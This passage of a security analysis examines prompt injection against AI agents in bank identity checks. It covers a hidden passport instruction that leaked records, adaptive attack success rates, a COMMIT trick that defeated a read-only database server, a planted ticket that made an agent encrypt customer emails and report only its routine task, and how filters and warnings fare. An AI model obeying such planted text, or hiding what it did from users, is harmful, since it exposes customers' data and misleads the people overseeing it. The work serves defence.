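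TrendAI also doesn't define a partial success. The agent might have copied one customer's name but not the passport number. Or it might have read other customers' records without writing them anywhere, in which case the attacker would have seen nothing. TrendAI argues that partial successes matter as much as full ones because a model that partly complies today may fully comply on another run. That is possible, but without a definition, readers can't tell how many of the marked runs exposed data that an applicant could have read.

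The 2,600 runs tested each of the 200 texts once on each of the 13 models, so the results can't show which texts work reliably and which succeeded by chance. TrendAI doesn't say whether all 200 texts were read from an image by OCR or given to the models directly as text. If the models received text, the test measured how they responded to the instructions, not the chance of getting those instructions through a passport photograph. It is also unclear what agent software the models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek ran in, and that software can affect whether a model acts on what it reads.

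Even a low success rate could be useful to an attacker. Park asks who wins if a model refuses nine times out of ten. At that rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But a bank may notice ten applications from the same person, and each one leaves a passport image and often a selfie on file. Park's team could also read the agent's logs and refine a text that had nearly worked, while a real attacker would see only the confirmation page. An attacker could get round part of this by building a similar system and rehearsing on it, which is roughly what TrendAI did.

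### Limits of the demonstration

TrendAI attacked a system it built itself. Its researchers wrote the agent's instructions, chose its database permissions and decided which fields the confirmation page would show. Part II calls the result a proof of concept, and Simonchik describes the work as a research demonstration. Trend Micro refers more loosely to a "real-world stack", and Part I refers to three "production scenarios". The components are real products, but no bank ran this system, and the customer records in it did not come from a breach.

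The agent could read and write the whole database, with no checks on the values and no human review. Anthropic's KYC template and the AWS and IBM blueprint are stricter, since both limit which tools each sub-agent can use. TrendAI acknowledges that whether a real KYC system is vulnerable depends on its trust boundaries, validation and permissions. The demonstration doesn't show how common the weakness is, and nobody appears to have published a count of the financial firms that give a document-reading agent this much access.

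The test system also covered only part of a KYC check. It handled upload, OCR, extraction, storage and confirmation, but TrendAI doesn't describe any face comparison or forgery detection. Those checks might catch some doctored passports. A face comparison would not help if the attacker used her own passport, though that would give the bank her real name. A web page that accepts image files lets an attacker control every pixel, whereas if an app requires a live photograph, faint or tiny text might be too blurred for OCR to read.

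Using Claude Code as the extraction agent may have made the attack easier, because Anthropic built it to work out what a job requires and carry out tasks with several steps, and the hidden note described such a task. A bank might choose a simpler program that calls a model once and expects only data fields in return. However, TrendAI considered passports a difficult target because AI companies train their models to be cautious with identity documents.

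TrendAI sells security products and benefits when companies worry about AI agents. Part I is subtitled "Your AI Agent Is Already Compromised", which a laboratory test cannot establish about anyone else's agent. Its commercial interest is a better reason to doubt TrendAI's claims about how widespread the problem is than to doubt that the attack worked. TrendAI published a working text, the agent's instructions and execution log, and a video. Other researchers could rebuild the system from these, but none appears to have published a replication. Bulatov and Simonchik discuss the demonstration in articles that also favour their own companies' products.

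TrendAI also claims that the same technique works on energy bills, payslips, tax returns and transaction dispute forms, but it reports no tests on these. The claim is plausible for any system that turns a document into text and passes it to an agent with broad access.

The age of the models is another reason for caution. The text of the series doesn't list the 13 models from the passport test. For one of the support-ticket attacks, it names six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, all released in 2024 or 2025. Trend Micro's recap of the March talk already includes the 2,600 runs, so the passport test can't have covered models from the second half of 2026. TrendAI accepts that newer models may refuse texts that worked on older ones, but argues that attackers can reword their texts and that the exposure remains as long as an agent reads documents from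 outsiders and has access to valuable data. The gain from rewording depends on how well current models resist, which TrendAI's results don't measure.

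## How often hidden instructions work, and what filters change

TrendAI's 2,600 runs showed that text on a document can make an agent leak records, but the company published no success rate. Two other teams have published widely different rates for similar attacks. In one study, a line of text on a document image made two leading models carry out the attacker's exact command in 47% of test cases. In the other, attacks on the most vulnerable of 13 models succeeded in 8.5% of attempts.

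Much of that gap comes from what the teams counted. An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that work, or the share of goals that an attacker eventually reaches, however many attempts it takes. The first study counted goals and the second counted attempts. (Three Meta researchers are co-authors of both papers, so the studies are independent of TrendAI but not entirely of each other.)

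### One line of text on a document image

The higher figure comes from *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), which used 100 images from a public collection of documents paired with questions. Answering those questions is close to what a document-reading model does in a KYC check. In each test, a model received an image, an ordinary question about it and instructions from the operator. The attacker could change only the image, and added one line of text at the top.

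In half of the tests, the attacker wanted the model to call a tool. The operator's instructions told the model to call it only if the user's request explicitly required it, which was never the case. The researchers counted a success only if the model called the right tool with exactly the values the attacker had chosen, in the format that would run it. Announcing the call or writing it out as code didn't count.

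In the other half, the attacker tried to extract private data. The operator's instructions contained details about an invented person, such as a health condition or a financial event, and a request not to disclose them. The attack succeeded if the model's reply included the detail the attacker wanted.

Writing a plain instruction on the image worked poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may treat words in a picture as content to report on, especially when the user has asked for something else. Their own method adds a line that only asks the model to begin its reply with certain words. If those words are a tool call, producing them is enough to launch it. When the attacker doesn't know the answer, as with private data, the line gives the start of a sentence that would reveal it, and the model often finishes the sentence. The model can still answer the user's question afterwards,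 so the two requests don't conflict.

The researchers then automated the search for better wording. In each round, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 32 versions of the line, the researchers tried each on the target, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the replies from 1 to 10. The best version became the starting point for the next round. After 50 rounds, or 1,600 tries, the researchers gave up on that goal. Attacks that use the target's replies in this way are called adaptive.

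| Model | Tool call: plain instruction | Tool call: new method, first try | Tool call: up to 1,600 tries | Private data: up to 1,600 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 4% | 47% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 6% | 47% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 32% | 85% | 99% |

These rates are all out of 100 goals. On the two more resistant models, the new wording achieved little until the search improved it, and its first version worked slightly less often on GPT-5.5 than the plain instruction did. Half of the successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 took 17 rounds or more, which is over 500 tries. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro usually succeeded in the first round. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, made the tool call for 85% to 100% of goals.

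The line also had to be fairly conspicuous to work on the more resistant models. When the researchers made its background nearly match the page, the rate on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to zero. In the smallest text tested, it fell to 7% and 5%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 75% in both tests. So text that a compliance officer would overlook does not always steer a model.

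An attacker might avoid readable text and instead alter the image's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Evidence on how well this works conflicts. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, report 66% success without access to the target model's internals. Chen and colleagues tried three other methods based on altered pixels, and none made a commercial model call the tool for more than 10% of goals. They didn't test Yang's method, and they required an exact tool call, whereas Yang and colleagues counted whether the model carried out the attacker's chosen task.

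### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

The lower figure comes from a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The co-authors include staff from British and American government AI institutes and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the 13 targets.

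Participants planted text in material that an agent would read during its work, such as an email, a web page or a code file. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains planted instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Hidden instructions succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Agents that called tools were more vulnerable (4.8%) than agents that wrote code (2.5%), although the authors suspect that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training.

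The contest also measured concealment. In most scenarios, a program first checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then read the agent's visible reply and scored how well the reply hid what had happened. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every check that applied.

This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. Only 24% of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed, so its rate of harmful action was about 2%. In an automated KYC check, nobody may read the agent's closing message. An applicant who wants a record changed wouldn't need the agent to hide the change, so the rates of harmful action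 would be the better guide.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The two studies' results are much closer when counted the same way. Contest participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, which is in the same range as Chen's 47% and 85%. Chen's first-try rates of 4% and 6% on the two more resistant models are also in the same range as the contest's per-attempt rates.

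The remaining differences are harder to separate. The models were from different generations, and only Dziemian and colleagues required concealment. Contest participants saw the models' replies and could adapt, but they moved between models and scenarios as they liked, whereas Chen's software pursued each goal until it succeeded or ran out of tries.

Most contest scenarios used text, while Chen and colleagues put their instructions in an image. The image doesn't seem to have made the attacks easier, since plain instructions in an image rarely worked. They included the image in the user's own message, but they expect attacks to succeed less often when software passes the image to the model as a tool result, because companies train models to give tool results less authority than user messages. They didn't test this. A bank's engineers choose between the two arrangements when they build the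 system, perhaps without thinking of it as a security decision.

### What an applicant can and can't do

An applicant controls the whole image, as Chen's attacker did. She can also guess roughly what the bank will ask the model, and she may see some of its answers.

An outside attacker would know much less about the system than either study assumed. The contest run by Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the entire conversation up to the planted text and told them which action to aim for. They call their rates an upper bound for a single exchange. Chen's attacker wrote the tool's exact name and values into the planted line, but an outsider wouldn't know what a bank calls its tools. The attacker might not need the name, because the agent in TrendAI's test worked out which tool to use. Neither the contest nor Chen's study measured how often that happens.

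The 90% to 99% figures for private data come from tests in which the private details were already in the text that the model received. In a KYC check, a model that reads passports would normally have to fetch other customers' details with a tool first, so the tool-call figures are more relevant. The higher figures would apply more directly if a bank put real customers' files into the model's instructions as worked examples, or handled several applicants in one conversation.

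No bank would let an applicant upload 1,600 passports, but she could try out hidden instructions elsewhere, because the models in these tests are commercial products and anyone can pay to send them images. Chen and colleagues tested two ways her trials might differ from the bank's system.

In the first, they perfected the line against Claude Opus 4.7 and then used it on a different model. It made GPT-5.5 call the tool for 20% of goals and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 39%. Both are a little under half of what attacking those models directly achieved. (The paper's text describes these fractions as the share of lines that beat Claude and also beat the other model. That fits the result for GPT-5.5 but not the one for Gemini.)

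The second test kept the same model but moved the line to another document with a different question. The line worked for 30% of goals on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An applicant who had to guess both the model and the prompt would presumably succeed less often than in either test, but how much less is unknown.

Photographing the document would probably lower the rate further, because Chen's lines were crisp text added to clean digital images, and phones usually compress pictures somewhat when saving them. When the researchers compressed the images heavily, the rate fell to 21% on GPT-5.5, 24% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 65% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who expected this could test the instructions on compressed photographs first.

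### Repeated tries

If each upload has the same chance p of working, and no upload affects another, the chance that n uploads all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the contest's lowest success rate, 0.5%, 200 uploads give about a 63% chance of at least one success. At its highest, 8.5%, 50 uploads give about a 99% chance.

| Chance per try | 3 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
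|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 8.5% | 23% | 59% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but published results suggest that they are not. On a Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. The success rate was 17.8% after one try and 78.6% after 200, a level the formula would reach after eight.

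The contest allows another rough check of the formula. If participants had spread their 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 evenly across the 37 scenarios, each scenario would have received about 324. At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, the formula predicts at least one success in about 30 scenarios, but attempts succeeded in only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the shortfall.

The formula overestimates success because an average rate mixes easy goals with hard ones. If an attacker succeeds at one goal on half of all tries and never succeeds at nine others, the average success rate is 5% per try. The formula then predicts near-certain success after 100 tries, but the attacker will have reached only one of the ten goals.

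A particular bank's model, prompt and tools amount to one such goal, which might be the easy one or one of the nine hard ones. The bank would have to test its own system to find out which, and should try each attack many times, because Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had already succeeded often failed when rerun on the same model.

Upload limits reduce n, the number of tries. With three uploads, an applicant's chance of at least one success would be 1.5% at the lower rate and 23% at the higher one, if the tries were independent. A limit helps less when one person applies under several names, so the bank would need to count tries by device or face as well as by name. A limit is most useful against people who have to experiment on the bank's own system, because an applicant who has already found a hidden instruction that works on a similar system may need only one upload.

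### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to follow instructions it finds in a document. Chen and colleagues tested two such warnings, along with several ways of processing the image. They measured how often the injected instructions they had already refined against the undefended models still triggered the tool call.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
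|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning: text in images is data, not commands | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning: call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Heavy compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halve the resolution, then enlarge again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Add OCR text, with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Add unfiltered OCR text between two warnings | 21% | 6% | 5% |

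The warnings helped a lot on two models and hardly at all on GPT-5.5. The second warning included an example of the attack's typical wording, but GPT-5.5 still made the call for 46% of goals. Blurring the image nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 but left its success rate on Gemini at 57%. A bank that relied on results from one model could choose the wrong defence for another.

These figures probably overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker did not adapt to them. The search had already raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.7 from 4% to 47% when there was no defence, and an attacker could run the same search with the warning in place. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive text attacks succeeded against every combination of model and defence tested.

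Another of their experiments did test warnings against an adaptive attack. It simulated OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, connected to a public chat channel. OpenClaw's instructions forbid the model from following commands in outside material, and its software wraps strangers' messages in further warnings. The attacker tried to make the assistant overwrite one of its configuration files. Text-only attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 but worked for 32% of goals against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

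The researchers then paired an image with a text message that imitated the end of the wrapped section, so that what followed appeared to come from the assistant's owner. The rates rose to 90% and 100%. One such pair also worked on a real OpenClaw agent, which downloaded and ran a malicious script. KYC applicants often type their name and address into a form as well as uploading an image, so a model that reads both would give an attacker two places to put instructions.

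A warning to the model about hidden instructions takes almost no effort to add and stops some attacks copied from elsewhere, so a bank has little reason to leave it out. But the model can still fail to follow the warning.

### Classifiers that look for instructions

An injection classifier is a separate model that checks incoming material for instructions before the main model acts on it. The contest offers no evidence on how well such classifiers work, because the organisers asked companies to switch off their filters.

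Chen and colleagues tested filtered OCR, in which a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, copied out the text of each document and left out anything that looked like an injected instruction. Attack success rates fell but remained substantial, at 38%, 19% and 46%. However, the main model also received the original image, which still contained the injected instruction. A bank could pass on only the filtered text, so that an attack would have to get past the filter to work, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

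According to VentureBeat's report on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's extra safeguards cut the success rate of attacks after 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1% when the model operated a screen. A persistent attacker therefore still succeeded more often than not. Anthropic has since replaced that model, and operating a screen is very different from reading passports.

An attacker can look for text that passes a classifier and still steers the main model, as Check Point's disguised prompts did with small gatekeeper models. In a KYC check, the attacker can also make a request sound like office routine. TrendAI's note about an unfinished processing step contained no obvious attack, so a classifier would have to judge whether such a note belonged in the document. That should be easier for a passport, which has a fixed layout and no reason to contain sentences about processing, than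 for an employer's letter.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a month, and ten contain planted instructions. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of honest applications would send staff about 1,000 honest applications along with the nine attacks. If the bank makes the classifier less strict to reduce this work, more attacks get through.

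### Lists of known attack phrases

A simpler filter searches for phrases from earlier attacks. It is fast and predictable, and it catches people who reuse published text. Attackers in the contest did reuse text. One template, which told the model it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. A list that included the template's typical wording would have stopped most of those copies.

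It would have made little difference to the total. Dziemian and colleagues found five such families of near-identical attacks that worked in three or more scenarios, containing 117 attacks in all, at most a few per cent of the successes.

When the attempts are grouped by strategy, no single strategy stands out enough to make a good target for a phrase list. Fake reasoning, written to look like the model's own, had the highest success rate at 4.3%. Explicit orders to break the rules, which a phrase list would catch most easily, worked 3.4% of the time. Attacks that hid the request inside ordinary-looking content, which may contain no telltale phrase, also worked 3.4% of the time.

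Attackers can also reword instructions easily. Chen's attacking model produced 32 versions per round, and some of the successful wording in the private-data tests resembled compliance notices or form instructions. A blocklist broad enough to catch that language would also block a lot of genuine paperwork. Contest participants also wrote in other languages or used invisible characters. If the model reads the photograph directly, the bank also has to run OCR to get text it can check against the list.

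### Newer models

Replacing the model has reduced successful attacks more, and more consistently, than any filter in these studies. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all the models. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison somewhat favours the newer model, because 344 of the attacks came from people who had been targeting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

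Anthropic's models show the same trend on a Gray Swan benchmark. The attack success rate after 15 tries was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios with a web browser. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of all possible ones, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

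Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested as agents. Those requests came from the user, which in a KYC check would be the bank. But if a model mistakes a line on a passport for the user's request, its willingness to refuse is the next safeguard.

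OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are higher but not comparable, because they are rates per attempt in OpenAI's own test environments, while Anthropic's 2.0% allows the attacker 15 tries on a different benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in an August update, OpenAI put the average success rate of instructions hidden in files, emails and other material at 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% for the three versions of the model. For attacks that the user typed directly, the rate on the first version was about 0.05%, roughly 75 times lower. OpenAI has since published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in September.

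A firm that checks passports may not buy the model that best resists hidden instructions. Anthropic recommends its cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, including extraction, according to the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a computer through its screen. That gap may matter little here, since reading passports doesn't involve operating a computer.

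None of these benchmarks uses identity documents. A bank that still runs a 2025 model has that model's attack success rate until it upgrades, even if the latest system card reports a lower one. Attackers get better models too, and Chen's search used a model to write the attacks. Upgrading is still worthwhile, but it doesn't replace limits on what the agent can reach.

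## Which internal systems the model can reach

No filter or model stops every hidden instruction, and the damage from one that succeeds depends on which systems the agent's service account can reach. Engineers who connect the account to a system may not consider that text in an applicant's passport can then influence that system.

### The confused deputy

The privilege gap that TrendAI blamed for the passport leak is a new form of the confused deputy, an old security problem in which a trusted program misuses its authority on an outsider's behalf.

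Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a compiler overwrote billing records at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), which applies the idea to AI agents, dates the incident to 1977. Customers could run the compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a protected directory, so Tymshare's engineers had given it permission to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the file.

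The customer had no access to the billing file and didn't need any. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when the engineers gave the compiler access to the directory. The compiler then had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, with no way to specify which it was using for a particular file.

A document-reading agent is in much the same position. When it queries the passport table, the database checks the agent's service account but cannot distinguish a query that originated in the bank's instructions from one that originated in a line on a passport. Connecting an extraction agent to another system is equivalent to Tymshare's change to the directory. The model and its prompt stay the same, but text that was harmless before the connection can now cause an action.

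The idea is more general than the privilege gap because it also covers damage and chains of programs. The Tymshare customer learned nothing but still destroyed the bills. In a chain, an outsider steers one program that then steers another. Hardy's compiler was easier to defend than a language model because the customer could choose only a file name, whereas an applicant who steers an agent may also influence which action it takes.

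### Three conditions for stealing data

To steal data through a confused deputy, an attacker also needs a way to receive it. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that theft becomes possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that an attacker can use to steer it, and some way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The argument is useful to a bank because it doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists malicious instructions.

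Willison also writes that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that meets all three conditions. That is too strong for current models, given how many attempts failed in the Gray Swan contest. Theft is possible from a system that meets all three, but the bank still has to test how likely it is.

A KYC agent can't avoid untrusted input, because its job is to read strangers' documents. Applicants also type in their names and addresses, send emails, and supply text that the bank stores and reuses. Trend Micro warns that agents often treat records in an internal database as safe, so an attacker can plant an instruction there for another agent to read later.

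Even in Design A, where the model has no tools, text from a document can later reach a system that does. For example, the model could copy an odd sentence from an employer's letter into the "employer" field. Months later, an AI customer-service agent with tools could read that field while answering a question about the account, without ever having seen the letter. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this with KYC records, though each step is ordinary.

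**Private data.** An agent without a database connection may still hold other people's data in a shared memory or in the examples in its prompt. Kroll's *LLM Risks* (2024) describes a model on a document-storage site that can open every user's files but whose prompt tells it to fetch only the current user's. The prompt is the only barrier, and an injected instruction may override it.

Some data about the applicant may also need to be kept from her, such as a fraud score, a possible sanctions match or an investigator's suspicion. An agent that can read only her record could still reveal this information to her, and in many countries it is illegal for a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her to the authorities.

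Stolen data can leave the system through a tool's web request, an image that the user's browser loads, or a link that the user clicks. Willison calls the possible routes "almost limitless" and says that vendors usually close a route when researchers report a leak through it.

A KYC service can't easily close some of the routes by which data could leak. It shows applicants their details to confirm, which is how the data got out in TrendAI's passport test, and it emails them about missing documents. Support staff or software answer their questions. The decision itself could also leak a little information. A hidden instruction might tell the agent to request proof of address only if a named person already has an account, and the applicant would learn the answer from whether the request arrived. Stealing a database this way would be very slow, but the method would be enough for someone trying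 to find out where a former partner banks.

An attacker might also reach internal data through an approved supplier. Microsoft describes an attack pattern in which a finance team's agent uses an approved outside service to check the bank details on invoices. Someone changes the description of the service's tool, which the agent reads to learn how to call it, and adds an instruction to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices. The agent complies, calling only the approved server, and the service logs the summary for the attacker.

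A KYC agent makes similar calls to credit bureaus and identity registers. But the attacker Microsoft describes controls the outside service, which an applicant normally doesn't. An applicant might get an agent to send a stranger's details to a credit bureau, but would still have to retrieve them from the bureau.

I think access to private data is the condition a bank can do most about. The bank has to accept the applicant's document and send her an answer, but the agent rarely needs to see anyone else's file.

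### A read-only connection that allowed writes

A bank might expect a read-only database connection to keep the agent from leaking stolen data by writing it into a record that the attacker can see. TrendAI tested such a connection with an agent that handled customer-support tickets in a simulated software company.

The agent's service account could read a table of authentication tokens, session tokens and API keys that customers couldn't see. The agent connected to a PostgreSQL database through a widely used MCP server that was built from Anthropic's reference code and advertised as read-only. An attacker submitted a ticket that looked like an internal procedure. The agent followed it and made two calls, one to read every token and one to write them all into the ticket's comments. The attacker opened the ticket and read the tokens.

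The second call worked because the server enforced read-only access through a transaction, which is a group of commands that the database treats as a unit. The server started a read-only transaction before each query, then passed on the agent's text unchanged. PostgreSQL accepts several commands in one message, so the text could begin with COMMIT, which ends a transaction. Any commands after that ran with the account's full permissions.

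Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) had already described the flaw publicly in August 2025. A researcher first reported it privately in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic fixed the source code and archived the project on the same day in May 2025, but the packages people downloaded still had the flaw. One was getting about 21,000 downloads a week at the time of Datadog's report. On 28 January 2026, TrendAI reported the Docker version, a ready-to-run copy with more than 100,000 downloads, and Docker then removed it.

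TrendAI says the flaw was public for more than a year before the removal. Datadog's dates put it at about five months, although Anthropic had known about the flaw for longer through its bug-reporting programme. The download count doesn't show how many companies connected the server to an agent that reads strangers' text.

Two details limit how far the test generalizes. The ticket named the table of tokens and included the COMMIT trick, so the attacker had to know both, whereas the passport text named no tool or table. The agent's normal duties also included replying in the comments, which a read-only connection shouldn't allow, and TrendAI doesn't explain how the agent would have posted a legitimate reply. If the agent had another way to post comments, the attacker could have used that instead of the flaw.

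Datadog found that an attacker could disrupt other people's queries even when the account had no permission to change data. The attacker could end the read-only transaction and cut the time limit for queries to one millisecond. Other queries on the same connection would then fail until the server replaced the connection.

AWS's MCP server for PostgreSQL, which is still maintained, also had two similar flaws before version 1.1.7. AWS's security bulletin *CVE-2026-85787* (4 September 2026) explains that the server's list of forbidden commands was incomplete, so an attacker could change data by planting text in the material being processed.

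AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) followed five days later and is more serious. In the default read-only mode, planted text could make the database run commands on its host computer. This affected only databases that the customer ran itself, and only if the agent's account had very broad privileges. A successful attack would give the attacker a foothold inside the customer's network. Neither bulletin mentions an attack on a customer.

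### A two-cent transfer at bunq

The tests described so far used systems that researchers had built. Blue41, a security company, instead tested the AI assistant of bunq, a bank with more than 20 million customers. The assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts and isn't part of a KYC check.

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, explain that an attacker only had to send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer later asked the assistant for her recent transactions, it fetched them and read the description. Its reply contained a phishing message presented as a request from the bank to log in again. Such a message can quote the customer's real transactions, and it appears inside the bank's own app.

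This was a controlled demonstration, not an attack on bunq's customers. The bank already had filters against prompt injection, but the description didn't look malicious on its own. Blue41 and bunq jointly tested the bank's fixes and found that they worked.

The case fits Willison's third condition only loosely, because the assistant sent its message to the victim rather than the attacker. The victim would then have had to hand over her login details herself. A bank that checked only for connections to outside addresses could miss this attack, because the reply went to the right customer over the normal channel.

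An applicant could try something similar wherever one person's document affects a message to another. When a company applies, for example, a bank may collect documents from one director and then write to the others. If one agent does both, text in the first director's document could influence the emails to the others. This is an inference from the bunq case, and no one seems to have tested it.

### Harm without theft

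An attacker who wants to cause damage doesn't need a way to get data out. TrendAI showed this with another support agent, which read new tickets on a schedule and set their priority with no human involved. The agent ran in OpenCode, an open-source programming tool, and had ordinary read and write access to a PostgreSQL database.

The attacker submitted a ticket through the public form with instructions for the agent to encrypt every customer's email address, using encryption functions that come with PostgreSQL and a passphrase the attacker had chosen. The agent turned those functions on and encrypted the whole column. It then set the ticket's priority, which was its real job, and reported only that. Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords. The attacker could then demand money for the passphrase, as in a ransomware attack, without having run any malicious software.

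TrendAI's researchers wrote the ticket with help from ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused at first, but in a separate conversation it suggested describing the encryption as a compliance policy instead of a command. The seventh version worked reliably. The researchers repeated the attack on six models, and in both Claude Code and an agent built with OpenAI's software kit.

The passphrase may survive in the log that PostgreSQL keeps of its changes. Managed cloud databases typically keep that log for several days, but a company that runs its own database may lose the log within hours. Backups would also help, though TrendAI notes that logins stay broken until someone restores the data. The agent's account also had much more access than its job needed. Setting a ticket's priority requires permission to change one column, but the account could also change every customer's email address.

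Willison (2025) concedes in *New prompt injection papers* that his three conditions cover only data theft. He prefers Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which widens the third condition to include changing state, meaning any lasting change to a system. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without human approval should have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally.

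Designs B and C have all three properties. Design A has only one, but an applicant can still use it to get a false date of birth into her own record. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover false information in an agent's reply. It considers this one of the less serious outcomes, but in a KYC check a false reply might be the attacker's whole goal.

Counting properties for each agent separately can also be misleading. In Design C, one agent may read the passport, another may connect to the database, and a third may write to the applicant. Each has at most two of the properties, but together they have all three if text can pass freely between them.

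### The systems around a KYC agent

The table lists the systems an agent might use in Designs B and C. "Documented" means researchers have demonstrated the harm in a test, usually on a system not used for KYC. "Inferred" means the harm follows from what the agent would need to be able to do, but there seems to be no published test of it.

| System | Usual need | Harm from reading | Harm from writing | Way out | Basis |
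|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Look for duplicates, store the new record | Other customers' passport details | False, altered or encrypted records | Confirmation page | Documented: TrendAI tested reading and writing |
| Document store | Fetch the applicant's files | Other people's passport scans and payslips | Swapped or deleted evidence | File preview or summary | Reading: hypothetical example from Kroll. Rest inferred |
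| Sanctions screening | Check a name against lists | Who else the bank has flagged | A real match dismissed | Status message | Inferred |
| Case management | Send doubtful files to staff | Investigators' notes | A case closed, or a false note that someone reviewed it | Reply to a support ticket | Way out documented by TrendAI. Rest inferred |
| Account opening | Open the account after approval | Other customers' account numbers and limits | An account opened without checks | Welcome message | Inferred |
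| Credit bureaus | Confirm address and credit history | A stranger's credit file | Unwanted searches, large bills | The search request itself | Way out: Microsoft describes a similar one. Rest inferred |
| Messaging | Ask for missing documents | Other customers' correspondence | Phishing in the bank's name | Any message the agent sends | Phishing documented at bunq, in a chat. Rest inferred |
| Stored credentials | None for the model itself | Keys to other systems | Services locked out | Any text the attacker can see | Reading documented by TrendAI. Rest inferred |
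| Other agents | Divide up the work | What they took from other applicants' files | Instructions passed to an agent with more access | Whatever the other agent can send | TrendAI describes the handover but reports no test |

Few agents would have all of these. Anthropic's KYC template has only three, while the blueprint from AWS and IBM extends to core banking.

Checking an agent's write permissions is not enough to protect sanctions screening. The agent supplies the name, so it can defeat the screening without permission to dismiss a match. It could send a slightly different spelling or somebody else's name, and the service would correctly report no match. In Design C, the agent also chooses which steps to run, so a hidden instruction might cause it to skip the search and record the name as clear, regardless of its permissions on the screening service.

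Case management has a similar weakness, because staff who review doubtful files rely on the attached notes. If the agent writes those notes, an applicant who can steer the agent can also influence the reviewer, for example by having it write that a colleague has already checked the passport against the original.

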